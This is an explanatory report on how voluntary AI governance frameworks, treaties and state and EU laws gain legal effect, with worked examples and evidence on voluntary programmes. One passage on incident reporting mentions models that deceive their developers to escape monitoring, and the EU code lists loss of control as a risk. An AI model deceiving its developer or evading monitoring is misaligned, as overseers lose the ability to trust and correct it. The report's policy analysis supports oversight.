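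The reply explains the treatment of companies fairly well, and the concession did attract signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. But none of the five has ratified the treaty, so the Council has so far given up some coverage for signatures alone. The reply doesn't explain why defence is excluded. The Council's 1949 founding statute already puts national defence outside the organisation's work, so the negotiators had little room to include it.

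The exemption for national security also has less effect in Europe, because the Council's member states remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, even though its purpose was national security. People in the United States or Japan can't take their own governments to that court.

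#### Status in December 2026

The treaty has 21 signatories, twenty states and the EU, according to the Council of Europe's (2026) announcement of Albania's signature in June. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). A signature creates only a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and a state can end that duty by making clear that it will not ratify.

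The treaty still needs four of its five required ratifications, including all three that must come from member states of the Council. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. Fifteen member states have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but no EU country has signed separately. The missing ratifications will therefore probably have to come from these fifteen.

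The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait that begins with the fifth ratification, according to the reference page *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Overheid.nl still listed only one ratification on 23 October 2026, so the treaty cannot enter into force before February 2027. If four more signatories ratified it on 15 December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027. Some websites wrongly state that it took effect in November 2025.

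### Worked example: a wrongly refused benefit

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model, and a welfare agency uses it to read applications for disability benefit. The model misreads translated medical letters and marks the application of an applicant named Marta as inconsistent. She qualifies for the benefit, but a caseworker refuses her application without opening the file. The company is one of the accord's six signatories, and the country is a European state that belongs to UNESCO, adheres to the OECD Recommendation and has signed the Framework Convention.

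| Framework | What the company should do | What the agency or government should do | What Marta can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Test the model and document its limits | The agency tests it on its own kind of applications and lets people appeal | Nothing under the framework itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess foreseeable effects on people, if it uses the standard | The agency does the same, if it uses the standard | Complain to the certifier, if there is one |
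| OECD Recommendation | Provide information suited to its role | The agency gives Marta enough information to challenge the result, and the government promotes this | Cite the principle in a complaint |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Follow the ethical guidance | The agency discloses its use of AI and has staff who can correct decisions, and the government makes sure that someone investigates and redresses harm | Cite the text in a complaint |
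| Hiroshima code | Report the model's limits and unsuitable uses | Nothing | Read the report, if the company published one |
| White House Accord | Keep up its controls and audits | Nothing | Nothing |
| Framework Convention, if it were in force there | Follow the rules the state adopts for companies | The state makes sure that the agency assesses the risks and that Marta can contest the decision | Use the remedy in national law |

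None of these texts by itself entitles Marta to the money. If she complained to a certifier, it could review the agency's management system more closely and perhaps withdraw its certificate, but it can't overturn the refusal. If the company is a multinational, Marta could complain about it to a National Contact Point under the OECD's separate guidelines, but the contact point has no power over the agency that made the decision.

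The texts for developers don't cover the organizations that use their models. The company might report, as the Hiroshima code advises, that its model is unsuitable for deciding benefit claims, but the agency could use it for that anyway because the code isn't addressed to agencies. The accord is even less relevant, since an auditor could approve all the controls it calls for without testing a translated medical letter.

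The Framework Convention fits the case best, because the agency is a public authority and the treaty applies to it in full. If the treaty were in force for this country, the state would have to keep records of how the agency used the model, give Marta enough information to contest the refusal and provide an authority to hear her complaint. The company would have the same duties if it ran the checks for the agency, but would come under the looser rule if it had only released the model. Marta couldn't take the state to an international court under this treaty, because it has no procedure for individual complaints. After trying the national courts, she might be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

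For now, the useful remedy is an ordinary appeal under national administrative law. Australians relied on ordinary law in the Robodebt affair, after a government scheme used a crude automated calculation, simpler than AI, to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. Court challenges led the government to concede that the method was unlawful, and a class action ended in a large settlement. The frameworks could help in such an appeal mainly by producing evidence. An agency that followed the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 should have test results and records that Marta's lawyer could ask for.

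### Do the broadest texts bind least?

Broad scope and strong legal force are hard to combine, because governments negotiate harder over a text that will bind them. UNESCO's member states adopted a text that covers all AI from research to the end of its use, with no exclusion for defence or national security. They could accept this partly because the text isn't binding. The Framework Convention binds those who join, and its negotiators exempted national security and most research and let each state decide how to deal with companies.

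A framework with narrow scope can still lack legal force. The accord has six signatories and covers only frontier models, yet it binds no one. The six companies and one government involved could have written the short document as a contract. Legal force depends at least as much on whether signatories will accept penalties as on how many systems or countries are involved.

Some broad texts can have legal force. Almost any organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001, and a buyer can make it enforceable against a supplier, though only for that contract. The EU's AI Act binds companies and public bodies across 27 countries because the EU has a legislature and courts, which a group of negotiating states lacks. But the Act excludes military and national security uses, as well as AI developed solely for scientific research.

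The Framework Convention is also a partial exception, since it covers most civilian AI and will bind the states that ratify it. It can do both because it gives those states a wide choice in how to comply. A country with good administrative courts and data protection laws might be able to join without changing much. That should make ratification easier, but it would also limit what the treaty adds for someone in Marta's position.

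## How do voluntary frameworks acquire legal effect?

A voluntary framework can acquire legal effect without being part of a contract or treaty. Legislatures can copy its wording, protect companies that follow it, or require companies to publish and follow their own frameworks. Courts can treat a voluntary framework as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. Some of these links are fragile, as in Colorado, which passed a law that relied on the NIST AI RMF but repealed it in 2026 before it took effect.

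### Copying a definition

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by a list of techniques, including machine learning and statistical methods. Negotiators later replaced the list with wording close to the OECD's, including the condition that a system infers from its input how to generate outputs. The Act therefore covers a model that learned from past hiring decisions to rank job applicants, but not a payroll program that only applies fixed formulas. The OECD's definition was not binding, but its wording now helps determine whether a company can be fined under the Act.

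Copying also fixes the wording. If the OECD revises its definition again, the AI Act will keep the old wording until EU legislators amend it, and the EU's Court of Justice will decide what that wording means. A legislature can keep the law current by referring to the latest version of a document, but this gives the document's author some power over the law.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

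Texas took the second approach. Its 2025 AI law, TRAIGA, bans a few practices, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists fines of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

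The law also contains a safe harbour, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes as protecting a defendant that substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify. If NIST weakened the profile, the defence would also become easier to earn in Texas.

It is less clear whether a company must show anything else. Greenberg Traurig treats substantial compliance as sufficient. But the clause is part of a list of ways a defendant may discover a violation, and it ends with the words "an internal review process". On a stricter reading, the company must both follow the framework and have found the violation through its own review. A company that learned of the problem from a newspaper would then have no defence under this clause, even if it had followed the framework.

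The safe harbour may not matter much in practice, because the main bans require intent. A company that discriminated by accident has probably not broken this law, though it may have broken others, and one that did so deliberately would struggle to show that it followed a profile about reducing harmful bias.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave the NIST AI RMF a bigger role because the Act imposed a broader duty. Companies had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions about, for example, jobs and housing. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a company using AI for such decisions could show this care through a risk management programme consistent with the NIST AI RMF. A landlord who screened tenants with AI would thus have had a strong reason to adopt an otherwise voluntary framework.

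Colorado replaced its AI law before any landlord had to comply with it. Technology companies had objected to the cost, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the industry warned that firms would avoid doing business in the state. A working group proposed a replacement in March 2026, and the legislature adopted it nearly verbatim, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. LawFuel reports that the vote was 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programme and the annual impact assessments. It also drops the special defences, which companies need less without that duty.

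The remaining requirements are mostly about transparency. Companies must tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum fine at $20,000 per violation. The requirements take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay them.

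| State law | Role of a framework | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, TRAIGA | Following NIST's profile or a similar framework supports a defence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado, 2024 AI Act | A programme based on the NIST AI RMF helps to show reasonable care | Repealed in May 2026, never took effect |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | None | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers publish and follow their own framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
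| New York, RAISE Act | Developers publish their own framework | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers publish their own framework, and outsiders audit them | Due to start on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### Compulsory safety frameworks and audits

The laws in California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul. These developers have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the framework must cover thresholds for catastrophic risk, measures to reduce that risk, the security of model weights, and how the company governs its own use of its models.

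California's law also requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. A developer can state that it uses very few, but it must do so publicly.

A large developer that fails to follow its own framework risks only criticism under the Seoul commitments, but California can fine it up to $1 million. For example, if a company writes that outside experts will test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, and then skips the test for one model, it has broken Californian law. No law in the state requires that test, but the company is legally bound to follow its own framework.

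A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine may also encourage lawyers to make the text vague, because a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is hard to break.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits are meant to check whether companies follow their written commitments. An auditor could, for example, check a company's records for any promised biological tests that are missing. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that Illinois does not license the auditors. AI auditors also have few agreed criteria for deciding whether a safeguard is good enough, whereas company accountants follow detailed public rules. AI auditors may borrow criteria from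 NIST or ISO, which would give those voluntary texts influence that no legislature voted for. Other states are working on the gap. California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, and Virginia has ordered a study.

### Presumption of conformity in the EU

The EU has the most formal method of giving legal effect to standards. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and leaves most of the technical detail to European standards. The procedure has four main steps:

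1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for particular articles of the Act.
2. Their experts draft the texts, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
3. The Commission checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.
4. Whoever follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity: authorities take the company to meet the matching legal duty unless someone shows otherwise.

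A maker of hiring software need not follow the standard, but it must then prove by other means that its product is accurate enough. That is usually slower and riskier, so most companies follow harmonised standards where they exist. The presumption of conformity applies only to the parts of a duty that the standard covers. CEN's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption, because the Commission has not listed the adopted text in the Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is also a management system standard, whereas the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are mainly about the product.

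In 2016 the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. The dispute was over crushed stone that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin. In 2024 the court ruled that the public interest in reading such standards overrode the grounds for refusing access to them. That case concerned toy safety, but the same reasoning should help people who want to know what an AI standard allows.

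#### The code for general-purpose models

No harmonised standard yet covers general-purpose models, so the Act provides for a code of practice in the meantime. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants. A company that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, although it doesn't create a formal presumption of conformity. The Commission mostly checks whether signatories follow the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

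The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers must examine at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable limits for acceptable risk in advance, use outside evaluators in most cases, and release a model only if every risk is within its limit. Developers choose the limits themselves, as under the Seoul commitments, but they must send their framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office. The public sees much less, because companies publish summaries only in some cases.

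Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either. Refusing is lawful, but the underlying duties still apply, so Meta has to show in its own way that it meets the same articles. The Commission has indicated that it may examine non-signatories more strictly.

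### Standards in negligence cases

A person who suffers harm can sometimes sue for negligence even where no AI law applies. In most common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the damage. A voluntary standard can help a court decide what reasonable care required.

American courts sometimes use a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a clinic uses AI to sort photographs of moles and never tests it on dark skin. The test would have cost $40,000. Skipping it created a 2 percent chance of a missed cancer that would result in $5 million in damages, an expected loss of $100,000. Under the formula, the clinic should have paid for the test because it cost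 less than the expected loss. The patient's lawyer could cite the NIST AI RMF's subcategory on evaluating bias to show that such tests were a familiar precaution.

A lawyer could use the Generative AI Profile in a similar way. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for negligence and defective design. OpenAI denied responsibility. A year earlier, NIST had listed AI outputs that recommend self-harm among the risks of generative AI. That would support an argument that the danger was foreseeable, but not that OpenAI had handled it badly.

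Following a standard is useful evidence for a defendant, but it doesn't settle the case. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most other tugs had none either. Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Courts could apply the same reasoning to AI companies, especially because the main standards set no performance limits. A patient suing a clinic could accept that it followed every clause of ISO/IEC 42001 and still argue that the error rate it chose was unreasonable.

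### International standards in trade law

Trade law puts pressure on governments, rather than companies, to use international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that regulates products must use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, a rule that follows such a standard for an aim such as safety is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily.

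Peru used Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade to challenge a binding EU regulation that allowed only one European species to be sold as sardines. A voluntary international food standard also allowed names such as "Pacific sardines" for related fish. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru, partly on the basis of that standard, and the EU changed its rule.

The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO in 2021, so other members could comment on it under the same agreement. If the EU required makers of AI-equipped X-ray machines to use a test that conflicted with an ISO standard, an exporting country could ask why the ISO standard was not good enough. The EU might answer that the standard was ineffective for protecting fundamental rights.

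This route is weaker for the AI systems that cause the most concern. The agreement covers goods, but a chatbot that runs on a foreign server looks more like a service, and the WTO's rules on services give standards a smaller role. The NIST AI RMF comes from a single country's agency, so it probably isn't an international standard. Enforcement is also uncertain. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

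### Late standards and the postponed AI Act

The EU's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline for finishing the matching standards, which would have given companies more than a year to adapt. The first of the new drafts, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. That month the two bodies decided to let delayed drafts skip the final vote if the consultation vote was favourable, which saved time but removed a chance to object.

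In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties, citing the missing standards as a main reason. Under its initial proposal, the duties would start once standards and other guidance were available, or at a final deadline if these never arrived. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, lists these as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Job applicants in Europe who are wrongly rejected by hiring software will therefore wait sixteen months longer for these protections.

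The duties could legally have applied on time without the late standards, and the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards bodies fail to deliver. Other pressures also contributed to the delay. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and several governments had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the Act.

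But the missing standards made delay much easier to defend. A small company could reasonably complain that it had to prove "appropriate" accuracy before anyone had explained how to measure it. The EU had set a deadline in law, then relied on committees that work by consensus and face no penalty for being late. Legislators who rely on standards bodies should therefore prepare a fallback text before the deadline, so that slow committees don't help those who want a delay.

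### Preparation for law, or a way to delay it?

Supporters of voluntary frameworks argue that they let companies and officials try out rules before a legislature makes them binding. The three state laws are good evidence for this. Companies had been writing safety frameworks since 2023, so legislators knew what one could contain, and large developers could comply without creating a new process.

Critics fear that companies and governments use voluntary frameworks to argue that law is unnecessary. A company can praise a framework while it is optional, then oppose it as soon as a legislature attaches a duty to it. Colorado fits this account fairly well, because companies could already use the NIST AI RMF voluntarily, but the duty that would have given it legal effect never took effect. However, the Colorado law required much more than the framework, so companies that opposed the law did not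 necessarily oppose the NIST AI RMF.

The American dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws, known as preemption, is a useful test because the proposals changed so much between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026).

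The ban fits the critics' account because it contained no federal safety duties to replace the state laws. Frontier developers would have had little to follow beyond their own promises and general law.

President Trump returned to the issue in December 2025 with an executive order directing officials to challenge state laws in court and use federal money as leverage. Mondaq's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that the federal government later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens". It argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The argument has some force, since a model trained in one state is available in all of them, but it supports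 a national rule rather than no rule. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states had kept legislating.

In negotiations that month, the White House also proposed that Congress block state AI laws and in return pass federal rules on children's online safety, age checks and digital copies of people (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). None of these rules would replace a duty to manage catastrophic risks.

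Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan offered a closer substitute. Their draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would stop states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. It would also put similar duties into federal law. The comparison below draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis.

| Subject | Strictest of the three state laws | Federal draft of June 2026 |
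|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Companies publish one | The same |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2028 (Illinois) | Every six months, starting within a year of enactment |
| Auditors | No licence needed | Federal licence and supervision |
| Maximum fine | $3 million for a repeated violation | $1 million for each day of a violation |

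The draft would set stricter audit requirements than the state laws but give companies more time to report most incidents. A company whose model broke into an outside network without endangering anyone's life could take 15 days to report it, instead of three. The draft also leaves out one kind of incident that the state laws cover, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. But its definition of an incident doesn't require that harm has already occurred.

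The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but argued that Congress should narrow its preemption and somewhat strengthen its federal powers before passing it. Federal law could displace working state duties before the new auditors have licences and the new agency has staff. A simple remedy would be to keep each state duty in force until the federal one applies.

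Two later proposals also go well beyond a bare ban. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a bill that Senate negotiators were working on in September, which would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care would give voluntary standards a further role, since courts and regulators would need some way to decide what care requires.

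These proposals support the view that voluntary frameworks prepare the way for law, at least in their content. Nearly everything in the June draft has an earlier version in a company framework, a state law or an international pledge. But none of the proposals had become law by early December 2026, and bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January. The attempt to override state law has so far produced no federal safety duties, while the states have already enacted some.

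The White House Accord has not yet led to a law either. The House and Senate proposals both predate it, so neither was written to codify it, although the FRONTIER Act also relies on outside auditors. A law that added the accord's audits to SB 53 would strengthen California's system. But if Congress enacted only the accord's four layers and overrode state laws, developers would have to hire auditors but could stop publishing their safety frameworks, and California could no longer fine them for violating those frameworks.

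## When do voluntary standards change what organisations do?

Voluntary standards tend to change behaviour when outsiders can check what an organisation does and reward or punish it for the result. Most of the evidence comes from decades-old pollution programmes and is mixed. Nobody has published a study showing whether organisations that adopt the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 have fewer AI failures.

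### Reasons to comply without being forced

Customers often give organisations their strongest reason to adopt a voluntary standard. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs* (2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, reports that American carmakers require their main suppliers to adopt ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. A supplier that refuses could lose its biggest customers.

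A company may also want to protect a reputation it shares with its competitors. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

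An insurer might charge a hospital less if the hospital can show that it tests its AI systems. Membership of a programme is also a kind of informal insurance, because after an accident a company can say that it followed accepted practice, even if it joined only on paper.

Some companies join voluntary programmes to head off regulation or to get gentler treatment from inspectors. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to join 33/50, a programme to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. Innes and Sam (2008), cited by Potoski and Prakash, found that inspections of participants fell by 6.6 percent while inspections of other firms rose by 8 percent, although the agency had promised participants no favours.

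Finally, an organisation may fail to follow good practice out of ignorance. A small company might not know that it should test a hiring tool separately on older applicants, and could learn this from a standard. Standards can teach organisations without penalising them, but this only helps those that want to do better or would profit from doing so.

### Voluntary programmes as clubs

Potoski and Prakash analyse voluntary programmes as clubs. In economics, a "club good" is something that many members can enjoy at once but that the club can deny to outsiders, such as a golf course. A voluntary programme's club good is its reputation. Many certified factories can advertise their certificates without making each other's worthless.

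In return, members pay to meet the standard. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) reports that setting up an ISO 14001 system and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility. The public benefits if members then pollute less.

A voluntary standard fails if too many members use its name without doing the work it requires. Outsiders can't easily see inside a factory, so they judge all members alike, and those who don't comply damage the reputation of those who do. Potoski and Prakash describe three "swords" against this: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions.

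Strict rules also put companies off joining. If 200 companies each cut their pollution by 5 percent, they achieve more than 20 companies of the same size that each cut theirs by 30 percent. But a large membership doesn't help if the programme is so lax that companies can join without changing anything.

ISO/IEC 42001 fits club theory fairly well, since companies must pass outside audits to get a certificate and can lose it later, though there is little public disclosure. The NIST AI RMF isn't really a club. It has no members, and any company can say that it follows the framework, so saying so doesn't distinguish a careful company from a careless one.

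Customers can free-ride as well. Many people say they would pay more for greener products but then buy the cheaper ones. Organic food is an exception partly because buyers expect it to be healthier. A hospital similarly has its own reasons to pay for a well-tested sepsis alert. But someone choosing a chatbot gains almost nothing personally from the developer's precautions against biological weapons, so customer demand for precautions is likely to be weakest where the risks are most severe.

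### Worked example: two companies and a safety test

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are about to release competing AI models in a market worth $120 million. Proper safety testing costs a company $10 million and delays its release. If both test or both skip testing, they split the market equally. If only one skips, it gets two-thirds. A company that skips also has a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost it $200 million, an expected loss of $20 million. All the numbers are invented.

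| Expected profit, $ million | Birch tests | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests | Alder 50, Birch 50 | Alder 30, Birch 60 |
| Alder skips | Alder 60, Birch 30 | Alder 40, Birch 40 |

Alder earns $10 million more if it skips testing, whether or not Birch tests, and the same is true for Birch. In what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both therefore skip testing and earn $40 million each, although each would earn $50 million if both tested.

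In general, a company skips testing if the extra sales and savings from doing so exceed its own expected loss from accidents. Here, $20 million in extra sales and $10 million in savings outweigh an expected loss of $20 million. Harm to the public doesn't affect the decision unless the company has to pay for it. If courts raised each company's expected loss above $30 million, both would test even without a standard.

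The next table shows how outside pressure changes Alder's choice when Birch tests. If Birch skips testing, every figure is $20 million lower, so Alder's best choice is the same as when Birch tests.

| Arrangement | Alder tests | Alder skips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 50 | 60 | Both skip |
| Audit with no consequences | 50 | 60 | Both skip |
| $1 million fine, skippers always caught | 50 | 59 | Both skip |
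| $30 million fine, skippers caught half the time | 50 | 45 | Both test |
| Buyers pay $15 million extra for a certificate that anyone can get | 65 | 75 | Both skip |
| The same, but auditors deny the certificate to 80 percent of skippers | 65 | 63 | Both test |

A company gains $10 million by skipping, so a fine of $1 million, the maximum under California's SB 53, is too small to deter it even if the state catches every offender. The buyers' $15 million is enough only if auditors catch more than two-thirds of the companies that skip, because two-thirds of $15 million is $10 million. An audit combined with a buyer's preference can therefore succeed when neither would alone.

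Repeated competition can also encourage testing if the companies can see each other's tests. Suppose each would respond to a skipped test by never testing again. Alder would gain $10 million now by skipping once but lose $10 million in every later round, so testing is more profitable if the chance of another round is always above one half. The threat does little to deter Alder if it expects the next model to decide the race.

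### Formal models of AI pledges

Researchers have studied a similar race with many developers. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, a 2020 paper on AI races, models two developers who share a benefit *b* in each round in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost *c* and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*.

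| Developer's payoff per round | Other is safe | Other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Unsafe | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

With *b* = 120, *s* = 2 and *c* = 10, the formulas give 50, 30, 80 and 60. These are Alder's profits before its expected accident losses, which the model treats separately. Developers meet repeatedly, and the more profitable strategies spread through the population.

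*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) compares two policies in such a race. In the first, an authority punishes all risk-taking, which can also suppress fast work whose benefits would have justified the risk. In the second, developers choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely, and their peers or an institution penalise only those who break it. In a short race, the second policy led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario.

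The result depends heavily on the penalty, so it supports a law that fines developers for breaking their own safety frameworks much better than it supports the pledges to the White House, which have no penalties. Someone must also notice when a developer breaks its agreement, which is difficult if the tests are secret.

Other assumptions in the model are also unrealistic. It treats developers as either safe or unsafe, although a real company can run half of its tests. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a review of this work, acknowledges this simplification. The basic model also lets any developer interact with any other, whereas a handful of companies dominate frontier AI. The model is therefore better at showing why penalties matter than at predicting how much safety a particular pledge would produce.

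### Why better members don't prove a better programme

Suppose 100 careful companies have two AI incidents each per year and 100 careless ones have six. If 80 of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones adopt a standard that has no effect, adopters will average 2.8 incidents a year and the other companies 5.2. The standard's promoters could truthfully say that adopters have 46 percent fewer incidents, even though the difference comes entirely from which companies chose to adopt it.

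This selection bias can also hide a real benefit. If companies join because they have problems, members may look worse than non-members even when the programme is helping them.

General trends can also make a voluntary programme look more effective than it is. Early research credited the 33/50 programme with significant cuts in pollution, but Innes and Sam note a later argument that the effect disappears once researchers account for these trends.

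### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies created Responsible Care in 1989, and their trade association required every member to adopt it. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but, like the NIST AI RMF, set no minimum level of performance. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

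King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. US law required these facilities to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join, and members improved no faster than non-members. In some estimates they improved more slowly, but the difference lost statistical significance once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. Even so, in later estimates that used data up to 2001 and corrected for which firms joined, members' plants polluted about 16 percent more than comparable plants.

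Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half during the years King and Lenox studied. A typical member could therefore have advertised a large reduction that Responsible Care did not cause.

From 2005, members had to obtain third-party certification. Club theory suggests this should help. Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared changes in accidents at members' plants with changes at other plants, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. They found that certification had no statistically significant effect. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but certification does not guarantee fewer accidents.

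The American nuclear industry seems to have done better. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged that the industry's own safety body had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The body had few members and the backing of a powerful regulator. Twice it passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which once ordered a shutdown. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on outside checks.

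Hadfield and Clark propose building this kind of pressure into AI governance. Governments would set the required outcomes, such as a low accident rate, and would license and audit private regulators. Companies could choose among these regulators but would have to buy oversight from one, so the system would no longer be voluntary.

### ISO 14001 and pollution

The results for ISO 14001 are more encouraging. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution rules, 151 of which were certified. In 2000 and 2001, the certified facilities were breaking the rules 11.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for the others, a difference of about four days a year.

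Potoski and Prakash estimated a much larger effect, about 25 days a year, after adjusting for facilities' earlier records and their decision to join. The adjustment makes sense because facilities with middling records were the most likely to seek a certificate, so a simple comparison could understate the benefit. But most of the estimated effect comes from the adjustment. The estimate is also imprecise, since the published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 52 days.

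These figures measure compliance with the law rather than pollution. In a companion study of over 3,000 facilities, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others. They suspect that ISO 14001 worked where the early version of Responsible Care did not because it required outside audits. That is plausible, but the programmes also differed in other ways. For example, each facility chose whether to adopt ISO 14001, while chemical companies had to accept Responsible Care to stay in their trade association.

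Larger reviews point in the same direction, but with less certainty than their size suggests, because many studies in this field are weak. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* combines 103 studies of 23 programmes and concludes that members improve more in programmes with more rigorous rules. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* identifies 37 relevant studies of eco-certification. Only 14 used credible methods, and only 6 of those found benefits.

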